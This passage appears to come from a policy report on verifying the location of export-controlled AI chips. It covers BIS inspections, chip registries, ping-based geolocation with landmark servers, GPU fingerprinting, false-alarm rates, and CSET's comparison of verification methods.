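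Choosing chips at random helps keep an owner from predicting which ones inspectors will check. If inspectors always checked the racks nearest the door, an owner could keep genuine chips there and sell the rest. Short notice gives the owner less time to move chips or build convincing replicas. An owner with two data centers could claim 1,000 chips at each but have only 1,000 in total, and with a week's warning could truck them from one to the other.

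CNAS would choose new serial numbers to check every two weeks, giving owners too little time to bring the chips back from another country. Short notice conflicts somewhat with Avellar's inspection procedure, in which the company submits its inventory and the names of its staff before the visit, because requesting those documents warns the company. Owners could instead file them on a regular schedule, so that inspectors could arrive unannounced. Inspectors could also visit two suspicious sites on the same day.

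### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has carried out end-use checks on all sorts of controlled goods for years. In an end-use check, an official confirms that a foreign buyer is genuine before a shipment leaves, or that the goods arrived and the buyer is using them as declared. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reports roughly 1,000 checks for 2021. Although the number has risen, the checks have to cover aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else on the control list as well as AI chips.

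A small number of export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. There were 12 of them in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In July 2026, Kessler testified that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The two figures may cover different jobs, so the number may not have doubled. Each officer would have to make between 65 and 135 checks to match the 2025 total.

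Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bureau's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, and its staff from 299 positions to 669. The overseas staff would grow from 25 to 65.

If each visit covered 300 chips, BIS's 1,840 visits could in principle cover more than half a million, far more than the 5,000 a year in CNAS's calculation. So BIS already makes enough visits to check a useful number of chips. Its difficulty is reaching enough different sites and having a registry to check the chips against.

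BIS has also failed to complete some of the checks it planned. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks in China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024 there were 174 checks for nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. The export total seems to include ordinary goods that nobody would want to check, which makes the low ratio less worrying. More seriously, of the 642 checks selected between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in BIS's computer system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

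Because of the delays, staff had not added the Chinese parties in 13 cases with unsatisfactory results to the watch list that triggers closer examination of future licenses. BIS managers learned of the overdue checks only from the audit, partly because their software could not send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. But a chip registry would produce far more discrepancies than 174 visits a year do, and a bureau that can't keep track of those visits would struggle with a registry even if it had a good sampling plan.

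Hidden trackers avoid some of these difficulties. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had placed them in some shipments. A tracker needs no help from the owner, and it works during transport, when a registry depends entirely on sellers' reports. However, it follows a box or server only until its battery dies or someone finds it, and a smuggler who repacks the servers may leave it behind.

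### Where the records run out

A new registry would start with no records of the chips already sold. When CNAS made its proposal in October 2023, it estimated that about a million controlled chips had been exported. The world now has more than 15 million H100-equivalents. BIS could order current owners to declare their chips and ask Nvidia and other designers for past sales records, but people holding smuggled chips would not come forward. For older chips, the accounting rule would therefore give only an estimate with a wide margin of error. This gap would matter less each year as newer, registered chips made up more of the total. Delaying the registry would widen the gap, because chips sold in the meantime would also go unrecorded.

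Resale remains a problem for chip registries. Avellar notes that a few large distributors sell to a much more scattered network of small resellers around the world. Under current law, Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for a reseller's actions only if they know it intends to divert the chips, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, since American export law "follows the goods." But fining a company in Malaysia is easier than obtaining its sales records, which may require the Malaysian government's help. Avellar doubts that a registry could cover re-exports from every country. It would be most accurate for the first sale, but diversion often happens later.

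Broken chips leave another gap in a registry, because nobody is sure how many to expect. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of export-controlled chips would fail each year. Avellar cites a later study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where the replacement rate was about 0.45%. In a fleet of a million chips, those rates imply 50,000 and 4,500 failures a year. The lower rate comes from real controlled chips, but it reflects only about five replacements a year at a single site, which is weak evidence for a worldwide rate. While the normal rate is this uncertain, an owner could report thousands of working chips as broken without looking unusual. The safest rule would be to accept a chip as destroyed only after an inspector or an approved recycler had examined the remains and matched them to the registry.

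Some owners will refuse to let inspectors in. BIS officers rate an inspection "unverified" when the buyer doesn't cooperate, when they can't get access to the site, or when they can't establish what happened to the goods. An "unfavorable" rating means they found signs of a violation. A regulator should be wary of treating the two ratings alike, because a data center may have honest reasons to keep strangers away from its customers' equipment, and the host government may forbid the visit.

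If an owner refuses an inspection, CNAS suggests investigating the owner and the chip's previous owners, and temporarily barring the owner from buying more chips. The threat of a ban should work well on a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but it would do little to deter a shell company set up to place one large order.

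## How a chip's distance is measured from the delay of its replies

Ping-based location verification can check on a chip every day from a distance, whereas every inspection requires someone to travel. It uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a landmark very quickly can't be very far from it.

The landmark times an ordinary attestation. It notes the time and sends the chip a random number to sign. When the signature arrives, the landmark notes the time again and checks that the signature is valid. If it is, the landmark converts the elapsed time, called the round-trip time, into an upper limit on the chip's distance. Several landmarks do this, and a central server combines their limits. The landmarks do all the timing, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock.

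If the owner of a chip in Hong Kong could predict the random numbers a landmark in Singapore would send, the chip could sign them in advance and send the signatures to an ordinary computer in Singapore. The computer would return the matching signature as soon as each number arrived, so the landmark would measure its distance to the computer instead of the chip.

Computer scientists developed most of these methods for cloud storage, where customers may want to check that a provider has kept their data in the country named in the contract. Brass and Aarne proposed using them on AI chips in a 2024 report for IAPS, a few months after a CNAS report co-written by Aarne discussed location verification. They also considered satellite positioning and methods based on internet addresses or nearby cell towers, but preferred timing because it is harder to fake.

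### From milliseconds to kilometers

The rule for converting time into distance is:

*d ≤ v × (T − t) / 2*

Here *d* is the distance between the landmark and the chip, *v* is the speed of the signal, *T* is the round-trip time, and *t* is the shortest time in which the chip could process and sign the message. Subtracting *t* leaves the time available for travel, and dividing by two accounts for the return journey. Light in a vacuum covers 300 km in a millisecond (ms), so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 150 km of distance.

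Suppose a chip's owner has declared that it is in Singapore, and the chip replies to a landmark there in 4 ms. If we ignore *t* for now, the chip must be within 4 × 150 = 600 km of the landmark. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 2,600 / 150, or about 17 ms. The regulator can therefore rule out Hong Kong without knowing anything about the cables between the two cities.

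But the regulator can't be sure that the chip is in Singapore, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, might also answer in 4 ms. To rule out Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city about 20 km from central Singapore, a reply would have to arrive within 0.13 ms. Timing is therefore much better at showing that a chip has stayed out of China than at showing which side of a nearby border it is on.

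Most internet traffic travels through optical fiber, where light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. At that speed, each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 km of distance, so a 4 ms reply shrinks the circle around Singapore from 600 km to 400 km. The smaller circle may not contain the chip, because radio and laser links carry signals through air or space at nearly the full speed of light. A chip 500 km away with such a link could answer in 4 ms, and a regulator who assumed fiber would wrongly place it within 400 km.

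Brass and Aarne used the speed of light in fiber for their main calculations and suggested the vacuum speed as a fallback if faster links became a serious concern. In one of their examples, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way delay of 4.665 ms, or about 9.3 ms for the round trip. At fiber speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China, but at vacuum speed the limit is 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai.

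That doesn't mean the chip is likely to be in China. Brass and Aarne found that the real delay between Osaka and Shanghai was about 24 ms each way, five times as long as the delay from Tokyo. But a strict limit has to allow for the fastest connection that anyone could build, even if the internet is usually slower. After experimenting with real delays, they warned that chips that were where their owners said might fail the vacuum-speed test more than half the time. The better remedy is to keep the strict limit and move the landmark closer. If a landmark in Tokyo received a reply in 2 ms, the chip would have to be within 300 km of it, well clear of China at either speed.

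### Why the signing time matters

So far *t* has been zero. This treats all of the delay as travel time, so the circle may be too large but never too small. Subtracting a realistic signing time shrinks the circle. If the chip in Singapore takes at least 1 ms to sign, a 4 ms reply leaves at most 3 ms for travel, and the chip is within 450 km.

The regulator has to subtract the shortest possible signing time from the total delay, rather than the average. Suppose a chip normally takes 50 ms to sign, but the regulator can only be sure that it takes at least 40 ms. The uncertain 10 ms adds 1,500 km to the radius. If the regulator subtracts 50 ms, an owner who finds a way to sign in 40 ms can move the chip up to 1,500 km farther away without changing the total delay. Signing therefore needs to be fast, or at least very consistent.

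*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognizing each chip by tiny differences left by manufacturing, because an attacker with physical access could extract a chip's secret key. The paper's program makes different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the landmark can change the race by sending a different random number. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program matched 98.8% of results to the right chip, and all of them when it could use the better of two runs.

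Each run took about 2.9 seconds, though. A 1% variation would be 29 ms, which corresponds to 4,350 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, more than enough to hide a move from Singapore to Hong Kong. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an inconsistent running time could conceal a move, and that an owner might speed up the program by overclocking the chip. The method is promising for checking a chip's identity, but its runs would have to be far shorter or more consistent to measure distance.

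### How landmarks' circles overlap

Each landmark's limit is a circle on the map with the landmark at its center. The chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap. If the owner's declared address lies outside that area, the declaration is false.

Suppose the chip declared in Singapore answers landmarks in Singapore and Jakarta in 4 ms each. Each delay means that the chip is within 600 km of that landmark. The Singapore delay alone is consistent with the owner's declaration, but Singapore is nearly 900 km from Jakarta, so a chip in Singapore would need about 6 ms to answer the Jakarta landmark. The chip must be where the two 600 km circles overlap, an area between the cities that is mostly southern Sumatra and nearby islands.

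Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this with rented GPUs. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published locations. In a test of an Nvidia B200, 169 devices responded. The nearest had a round-trip time of 0.79 ms, which put the GPU within 79 km of it at fiber speed, or 119 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is the strict limit. For an older V100, the nearest usable device was farther away, and the smallest radius was 298 km. The devices timed replies from the server that held the GPU, not a signature from the GPU itself, so the test is better evidence about the geometry than about the full protocol.

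One device in the B200 test reported a delay of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far away its registered location was. That location was presumably wrong. A mistake like this is serious because a small circle in the wrong place may not overlap the others at all. Alpay and Alpay solved the problem by looking for the location that agreed with the most measurements and discarding the measurement that didn't fit. A regulator would have to do something similar, and should also know exactly where its own landmarks are.

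### Proving that a chip is nearby and finding a lost one

Congestion, detours and slow equipment all delay replies, and the owner can delay them too. Any delay enlarges the circle around the landmark in which the chip could be. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time one-sided evidence, because a fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark but a slow reply shows very little about where it is.

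If the owner of the Singapore chip added 20 ms to its 4 ms reply, the limit would grow from 600 km to 3,600 km. The circle would then include Hong Kong, which would only raise suspicion. An owner whose chip is really in Hong Kong would need to shorten the delay, but can't remove the 17 ms that the signal needs to travel. The main ways around this are to steal the chip's key or take over a landmark, and both are much harder than adding a delay.

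Brass and Aarne therefore separate two tasks. The easier one is to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. A single fast reply to a landmark in an allowed country is enough, provided that the circle lies entirely within that country's border. An honest owner also has reason to help by connecting the chip properly and choosing a fast route. O'Gara and colleagues argue that the owner benefits from a cheap way to prove that the chips have not been diverted. Such proof might also make governments less inclined to extend export controls to more countries.

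Finding a lost chip is much harder, because long delays are a poor guide to distance. Internet traffic follows carriers' cables and business agreements, so its route is often indirect. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. They also found that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took 356 ms, slightly longer than the one to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

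A smuggler can make the search harder by adding delays, and can end it by disconnecting the chip. The regulator would still have the chip's serial number and the date its replies stopped, which would give an inspector a particular owner and site to visit. But ping-based verification works best when the regulator asks owners to prove where their chips are, and treats any chip without proof as unaccounted for.

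Measuring reply delays can't track chips that haven't been switched on. Avellar notes that a chip can't answer landmarks during shipping or in a warehouse, so diversion before installation would go unnoticed at first. The regulator would need a registry of when each chip should arrive and start answering.

### What Nvidia's chips can already do

Nvidia's data-center GPUs already have much of what a chip needs for the protocol. They support attestation as part of confidential computing, a feature that protects customers' data while a chip is processing it. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove.

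Software for collecting this evidence remotely also exists. In documentation for Trust Authority, its attestation service, Intel describes a program that runs on the server, gets the evidence from Nvidia's driver and sends it to Intel for checking. Even when the customer checks the evidence locally, the program relies on an Nvidia service to provide the reference values and confirm that the chip's certificate is valid.

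Ordinary attestation doesn't need to be fast. A bank that wants to know whether a GPU is genuine before sending it private data can wait a second for the answer. A landmark needs a much quicker reply because it uses the delay to work out how far away the chip could be. Nvidia would need to add a quick way for the chip to receive and sign a random number, as well as software to exchange messages with landmarks. Nvidia would also have to publish a reliable minimum signing time, or regulators would have to measure one. Brass and Aarne think existing security hardware could probably support these exchanges after an update to the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip.

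A GPU also has no direct connection to the internet, so the server's main processor, the CPU, has to pass messages back and forth. In a later implementation plan, IAPS says the CPU should only relay the GPU's signed messages and must have no access to its key. The signature identifies the GPU, but it also has to be part of the timed reply for the measurement to apply to the GPU. The CPU could answer a simple ping much faster than the GPU could sign a message, but that reply would show only where the CPU was, and the GPU could be on another continent. Newer products that put the CPU and GPU together reduce this risk by limiting how far apart the two can be.

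### Siting and calibrating the landmarks

A landmark can be an ordinary server rented from a cloud company, as long as the regulator knows where the server is. IAPS recommends placing landmarks in data centers with direct links to the internet providers that chip owners use. Traffic to some cloud companies first passes through their private networks, which can add delay. If a country's network is less developed, even messages between two sites in the country may travel abroad and back.

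The landmarks also have to be much closer to the chips than to forbidden territory. Over straight fiber, a chip 100 km from a landmark would reply in 1 ms, and the strict limit would be 150 km. Real cables are less direct. Tokyo and Osaka are about 400 km apart, but the strict limit in that example was 1,400 km, three and a half times the true distance. If that ratio were typical, a landmark 1,000 km from the Chinese border could be used to show that a chip was outside China only if the chip was within about 290 km of the landmark.

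Brass and Aarne would need only a few landmarks in each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because these regions are far from the restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, they would place one in each major city or subregion. They expected several dozen to be enough worldwide. AI Frontiers cites earlier research estimating that good global accuracy requires fewer than 500. The larger number makes sense for estimating a chip's location, but several dozen might be enough to show that it is outside China.

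These landmarks do not have to be inside a restricted country. Landmarks there would help locate smuggled chips more precisely, but local authorities could seize the landmarks or tamper with their clocks.

After installing the landmarks, the operator can calibrate them by having them ping one another. The landmarks' locations are known, so each pair shows how delay relates to distance in that region. IAPS would draw a curve that lies above about 95% of these measurements and use it to estimate the greatest likely distance for any delay. The resulting circles are smaller and more useful than those based on the speed of light, but they no longer guarantee that the chip is inside. About one honest measurement in 20 would lie above the curve, and a chip on an unusually fast private line might appear closer than it is.

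The regulator would be sensible to use both limits. It needs the calibrated curve only when a reply fails to meet the strict limit. The curve then helps it tell an ordinary slow connection in Osaka from something more unusual, and decide which cases an inspector should look at first. A calibrated estimate alone would be a weak basis for punishing anyone.

### Repeated tests and what to report

Data-center firewalls usually block unexpected messages from outside, so the chip's owner has to let the landmarks' messages through. In the IAPS plan, the chip first contacts one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the declared site. Each landmark then pings the chip about 20 times and keeps only the shortest round-trip time.

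Using the shortest reply time makes sense because delays can only add to it. If each ping had a 30% chance of avoiding congestion, independently of the rest, the chance of all 20 being delayed by congestion would be less than one in 1,000. But pings sent within a few seconds of each other often meet the same congestion, so the landmarks should also try again hours later. Extra attempts help an honest owner without helping a chip that is too far away to pass, because its signals can't travel faster than light.

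Repeated tests can also suggest that a chip has been moved, for example if it has answered in 4 ms for six months and suddenly takes 9 ms. Brass and Aarne, who credit Lennart Heim with this idea, note that a new internet route could cause the same change. IAPS would flag a chip only after consistently suspicious readings over hours or days. Before opening an investigation, it would check the route the messages took and ask the internet provider about it.

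The report on each chip needs little more than its serial number, the declared site, the time of the test, and the smallest circle within which the test could place the chip. It should distinguish chips that replied too fast to be at the declared site from chips that replied too slowly to confirm or rule it out. A reply that is too fast is strong evidence of a false declaration, while a slow one may only mean that the nearest landmark is too far away. Chips that don't answer belong in a third group, since they may be broken, switched off or in another country.

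In Avellar's version, BIS would periodically ask exporters or users to start a test, and the nearest landmark would record the result. The operator could compare the results with a chip registry and count the registered chips whose results placed them near a location such as Singapore. This would help with overseeing frontier AI by revealing large concentrations of chips, but it would not show whether 100,000 chips were in one data center or spread over ten. Brass and Aarne say detecting individual clusters would be impractical if the location were uncertain by more than several kilometers.

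### The H100 demonstration and what has followed

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers successfully demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100 AI chips, with landmarks running on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers. This suggests that an operator could rent much of the landmark network instead of building it. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page arguing for the bill, also cites working H100 prototypes as evidence that the technology is feasible.

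Avellar calls the H100 prototype rudimentary, but it is good evidence that a chip already on the market can take part in the protocol, and so that location verification doesn't have to wait for new hardware. None of these three accounts gives the reply times or describes any attempt to fool the system, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the system would work against a smuggler.

Google tracks the location of AI chips across its data centers for security, according to two people familiar with its operations cited by Reuters. This is easier than tracking chips held by others, because Google controls the buildings and has no reason to falsify the locations. Nvidia has since built optional monitoring software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

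Estimates of how long a full system would take vary widely. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, Avellar lists the method among those that could be ready in about a year, and Scher and Thiergart suggested two to four years. The shorter estimates are more plausible for a basic system, because a prototype and Nvidia's software already exist. A system that could withstand a determined government might well take longer, because someone would first have to attack it and fix whatever failed.

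Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 18-month project to install verification equipment on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute while the chips stay in normal use. Lucid will build the system, and the institute will decide how to attack it without showing Lucid the test plan in advance. One goal is to detect an unauthorized move of the GPUs. Lucid has promised to publish the results even if the system fails.

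## How far ping-based location verification can be trusted

Nobody has yet published the results of serious attacks on a working system, so most of the evidence about ping-based verification comes from studies that located ordinary computers over the internet. In these studies, the method was usually accurate enough to tell which country a computer was in. The studies are less useful for judging how well the method would work against smugglers. According to Brass and Aarne, most of the researchers were thinking of cloud storage, and few considered an owner who would spend heavily to hide a machine.

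### How accurate the measurements are

Researchers usually report accuracy as a median error, meaning that half of their location estimates are off by less than this distance. The IAPS implementation plan cites a 2022 study in which Kohls and Diaz achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks sampled from a network of 3,500 computers. In 2024 Sheng and colleagues reported similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. The two teams used different methods, so these results don't show that the United States needs five times as many landmarks.

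Other estimates of the error vary widely. Brass and Aarne give a range of roughly 10 km to 1,000 km, depending mostly on the algorithm. The lowest median errors they found, below 10 km, were in places with excellent landmark coverage. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart.

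Whether an error of 100 km matters depends on how far away the forbidden territory is. Singapore is far enough from Hong Kong that even a 1,000 km error would not confuse the two. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, which leaves a reasonable margin. But Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a typical error could place a chip on the wrong side of the border. IAPS would place landmarks most densely in areas close to forbidden territory, and it names Taiwan and South Korea as priorities.

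Supporters of the Chip Security Act cite a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) and say this gives near-perfect country-level accuracy. That is plausible for Singapore, but it doesn't follow for every country. A median doesn't measure how large the worst errors are, and a regulator who tests a million chips will see many of them.

These studies also measure how well a system can guess where a computer is, but for export controls it would be more useful to know what share of honestly declared chips pass the strict speed-of-light test. Brass and Aarne's rough experiments suggest that share could be below half.

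Networks also differ by region. China's internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, can lengthen delays and send traffic along unexpected routes. IAPS argues that this mainly makes it harder to locate a chip inside China, which matters little to a regulator who only wants to know whether the chip is still in, for example, Malaysia. Accuracy matters most in countries that import AI chips legally, and IAPS accepts that it still has to be measured there.

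Tests on AI chips are much scarcer, and when Alpay and Alpay took measurements on rented GPUs, they timed the server, not the GPU inside it. Nvidia must have far more data, since it says Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data-center GPUs, covers more than 100,000 of them. But the public description of the software's accuracy is vague. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* calls the accuracy comparable to that of other internet-based services.

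The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking the Chip Security Act would require was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that they could do it, but never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes both claims from MIT Technology Review. The tracking does seem untested against people who are trying to cheat, but the H100 demonstration and software that Nvidia already gives its customers make it hard to call infeasible.

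### What the distance limit depends on

Because no signal travels faster than light, a ping's round-trip time can set a maximum distance between a chip and a landmark. This limit holds only if the secret key stays inside the chip and the chip that signs the message is the same one that does the AI work. The landmarks must also report true times, and the chip must be switched on and connected to the internet.

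Any of these conditions can fail, but a leaked key is much worse than a chip going offline. The regulator can tell when an offline chip has returned no result. A leaked key lets another device send a fast, valid reply that seems to prove the chip is in the right place. More landmarks and better calibration would not help, because the measurement is correct but comes from the wrong device.

Brass and Aarne cite a 2021 study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a computer's estimated location by about 700 km. Sheng and colleagues designed their system to stay accurate even when a fraction of its landmarks are dishonest.

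The key is harder to protect because the chip may sit in its owner's building for years. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing feature, which supplies the keys, to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. A tamper-resistant design would make the key harder to reach, or would destroy it when someone tried. A tamper-evident design would leave damage for an inspector to find. Neither would make theft impossible, but both would make stealing each chip's key slower and more expensive. That matters more to someone who wants to move 10,000 chips at a profit than to a government that wants a few. Chips already in use cannot benefit, because the protection has to be built into the hardware before sale.

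How far ping-based location verification can be trusted depends on who owns the chip. Brass and Aarne borrow three categories of owner from CNAS. Minimally adversarial owners, such as American technology companies, spend little on cheating and very much want to avoid getting caught. Covertly adversarial owners, such as shell companies, will spend a lot but still want to avoid detection. Openly adversarial owners, such as hostile states, don't care whether they are caught.

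Brass and Aarne think that even an imperfect system would deter minimally adversarial owners and probably covertly adversarial ones. A hostile state would still face extra costs and make occasional mistakes. They compare the system to an email spam filter, which stops most junk mail but not the cleverest senders. That level of protection is useful for export controls, where catching most smuggling is a success. It is less reassuring for an agreement between rival governments, where the main concern is evasion by the most capable party.

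### Fingerprints as a second proof of identity

A fingerprint based on manufacturing differences, as Tee and Happel propose, would let the regulator identify a chip without relying on a stored key. Before the chip is sold, the regulator would run the fingerprinting program on it with each of a set of random numbers and record the results. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those numbers and compare the new result with the recorded one. The regulator could use each number only once, to prevent replays.

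Tee and Happel ran their test 480 times on 24 H200s, ten times on each GPU with each of two random numbers. Each fingerprint is a long list of values, and they compared two fingerprints by adding up the differences between corresponding values. They used eight of each set of ten runs as the recorded fingerprints and the other two as the later checks. For each check, they found the closest recorded fingerprint and asked whether it came from the same GPU.

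The program nearly always identified the chips correctly, and it made no errors when it used the better of two runs. But the test included so few chips that the true accuracy for paired runs could be as low as 98.5%. In a fleet of a million chips, a 1.5% error rate would mean 15,000 misidentified chips every time the regulator checked them all.

A regulator's task also differs a little from the one in the experiment. Picking the closest match out of 24 always produces an answer, even if the chip being checked is unregistered. A regulator would have to decide how close a match must be to count, which may be difficult because Tee and Happel found that two fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally differ a lot.

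Registration would also take time. Daily checks for five years would use about 1,800 random numbers. With eight runs per number at 2.9 seconds a run, each chip would need roughly 12 hours of registration before it leaves the factory. Weekly checks would cut this to less than two hours, which seems manageable.

Tee and Happel acknowledge that they don't know whether a GPU's fingerprint stays the same after transport, a restart or a temperature change, or as the chip ages. They also say they haven't shown that an owner couldn't simulate the chip well enough to produce the right answer without it. Nvidia keeps its design details secret, so Tee and Happel developed their fingerprinting program largely by trial and error. They suggest writing many such programs, so that an owner who had defeated one couldn't be sure which would come next.

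### Why so many alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate test raises many false alarms when most chips are where they should be. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000,000 chips, of which 10,000 (1%) have been diverted, and the test flags 90% of the diverted chips and 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 9,000 chips, miss 1,000 diverted ones, and wrongly flag 9,900. Only 48% of the 18,900 flags would be right.

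The result depends heavily on how common diversion is:

| Share of chips diverted | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 3% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |

A flag is thus much better evidence of diversion for a chip that went to an obscure reseller than for one at a large American cloud company, where diversion is presumably rare. For the same reason, flags become less reliable if the system deters diversion. If the threat of detection cut diversion from 1% to 0.1%, more than nine flags in ten would be wrong.

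Those 18,900 flags are about ten times the number of checks that BIS carried out on all controlled goods in fiscal year 2025, so BIS could not send an officer to check each one. The 1% rate of wrong flags is also only an assumption. If half of all honest chips failed the strict speed-of-light test, as Brass and Aarne feared, a regulator who treated every failure as an alarm would have about 500,000 alarms, of which about 2% would be correct.

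Repeating the test makes flags much more reliable if the errors come from temporary network congestion. Suppose the regulator flags only chips that fail two tests, and the results are independent. The number of chips wrongly flagged falls from 9,900 to 99. The number of diverted chips flagged also falls, from 9,000 to 8,100, but almost 99% of flags are now correct.

In practice, the two results won't be fully independent. A data center with a poor internet connection on Monday will probably still have it on Thursday. If half of the wrong flags have a lasting cause like this, about 5,000 chips that haven't been diverted will fail both tests, and only 62% of the flags will be correct. More pings won't fix that, although a closer landmark might. Repeating the test also won't find a diverted chip whose owner has broken one of the conditions the test relies on, since that chip will pass every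 time.

Counting flags by site helps more. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and the 10,000 diverted chips come from 100 of those sites, 100 from each. In a single round of tests, a site with no missing chips will have about ten flags, and a site with 100 missing chips will have about 99. If inspectors visit only sites with at least 25 flags, they will visit nearly all of the 100 sites with missing chips and, as long as the errors are independent, almost certainly none of the others. BIS already makes enough visits each year to cover these sites.

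A broken router could also produce 1,000 flags at an honest site. But those flags would all appear at once and disappear when someone repaired the router, whereas missing chips stop responding while the chips around them keep responding. A smuggler could stay below the threshold by taking ten chips from every site, but would need help from 1,000 owners. Site-level patterns are therefore a good way to detect large diversions but not the theft of a single server.

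With error rates like these, it would be unwise to penalize anyone automatically for a failed test. IAPS suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failing verification, but says nobody should use this until thorough testing has shown that the system is accurate and secure. In the first example, automatic shutdown would have disabled 9,900 chips belonging to honest customers.

### How CSET compared the alternatives

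In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a comparison of ways to locate exported chips, which Feldgoise explained in his interview with Tavenner. They compared five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes three techniques, which use GPS, the networks a chip connects to, or pings.

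CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some also weren't verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria, which would allow them to adopt a better one if somebody develops it.

GPS can locate a receiver to within about three meters under good conditions, far better than any ping, but accuracy alone isn't enough. GPS signals often don't reach inside data centers, and a receiver can't verify that an ordinary civilian GPS signal came from a satellite. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration in which researchers faked a GPS location with about $200 of equipment, and another in which a team steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. Europe's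 Galileo satellites now offer signals that a receiver can authenticate. IAPS suggests using these as a supplement near borders, though owners would have to install antennas.

Network-based methods locate a chip from its internet address or from nearby cell towers and wireless routers. In a city, nearby towers and routers can give a location accurate to between 50 and 500 meters. Owners can disguise these clues, and Brass and Aarne cite one demonstration of this that cost less than $120. Both GPS and network methods might be good enough for a company that has little reason to cheat, but they are a poor choice for catching one that cheats.

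Video is cheaper than sending an inspector. The cameras can be permanent, or an employee can carry one through the building while an auditor gives directions. Avellar warns that AI can now generate a convincing live video of a data center that doesn't exist. The auditor should therefore ask for things nobody could prepare, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code the auditor has just read out. The camera can also sign its footage with its own key, but this again requires protecting a key from the person who has the device.

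The one clear disagreement is over mail-in inspections, which CSET rejects on security grounds but Avellar rates as highly effective, the same rating as physical inspections and pings. Avellar proposes that BIS pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office through an established shipping company. BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. Avellar would begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

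CSET's argument is probably stronger when the owner is a serious smuggler. Avellar acknowledges that an owner might send a replica, or a different chip with the right serial number attached, so embassy staff would need training to spot them. A signature test on arrival would catch most such substitutions. But a parcel that arrives within 48 hours shows only that the chip was close enough to reach the embassy in two days, and a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours. For an owner with only a few chips in an unremarkable place, mailing one may still be the easiest check.

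Feldgoise and his colleagues compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and pings, by simulating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET therefore regards pings as more cost-effective and inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

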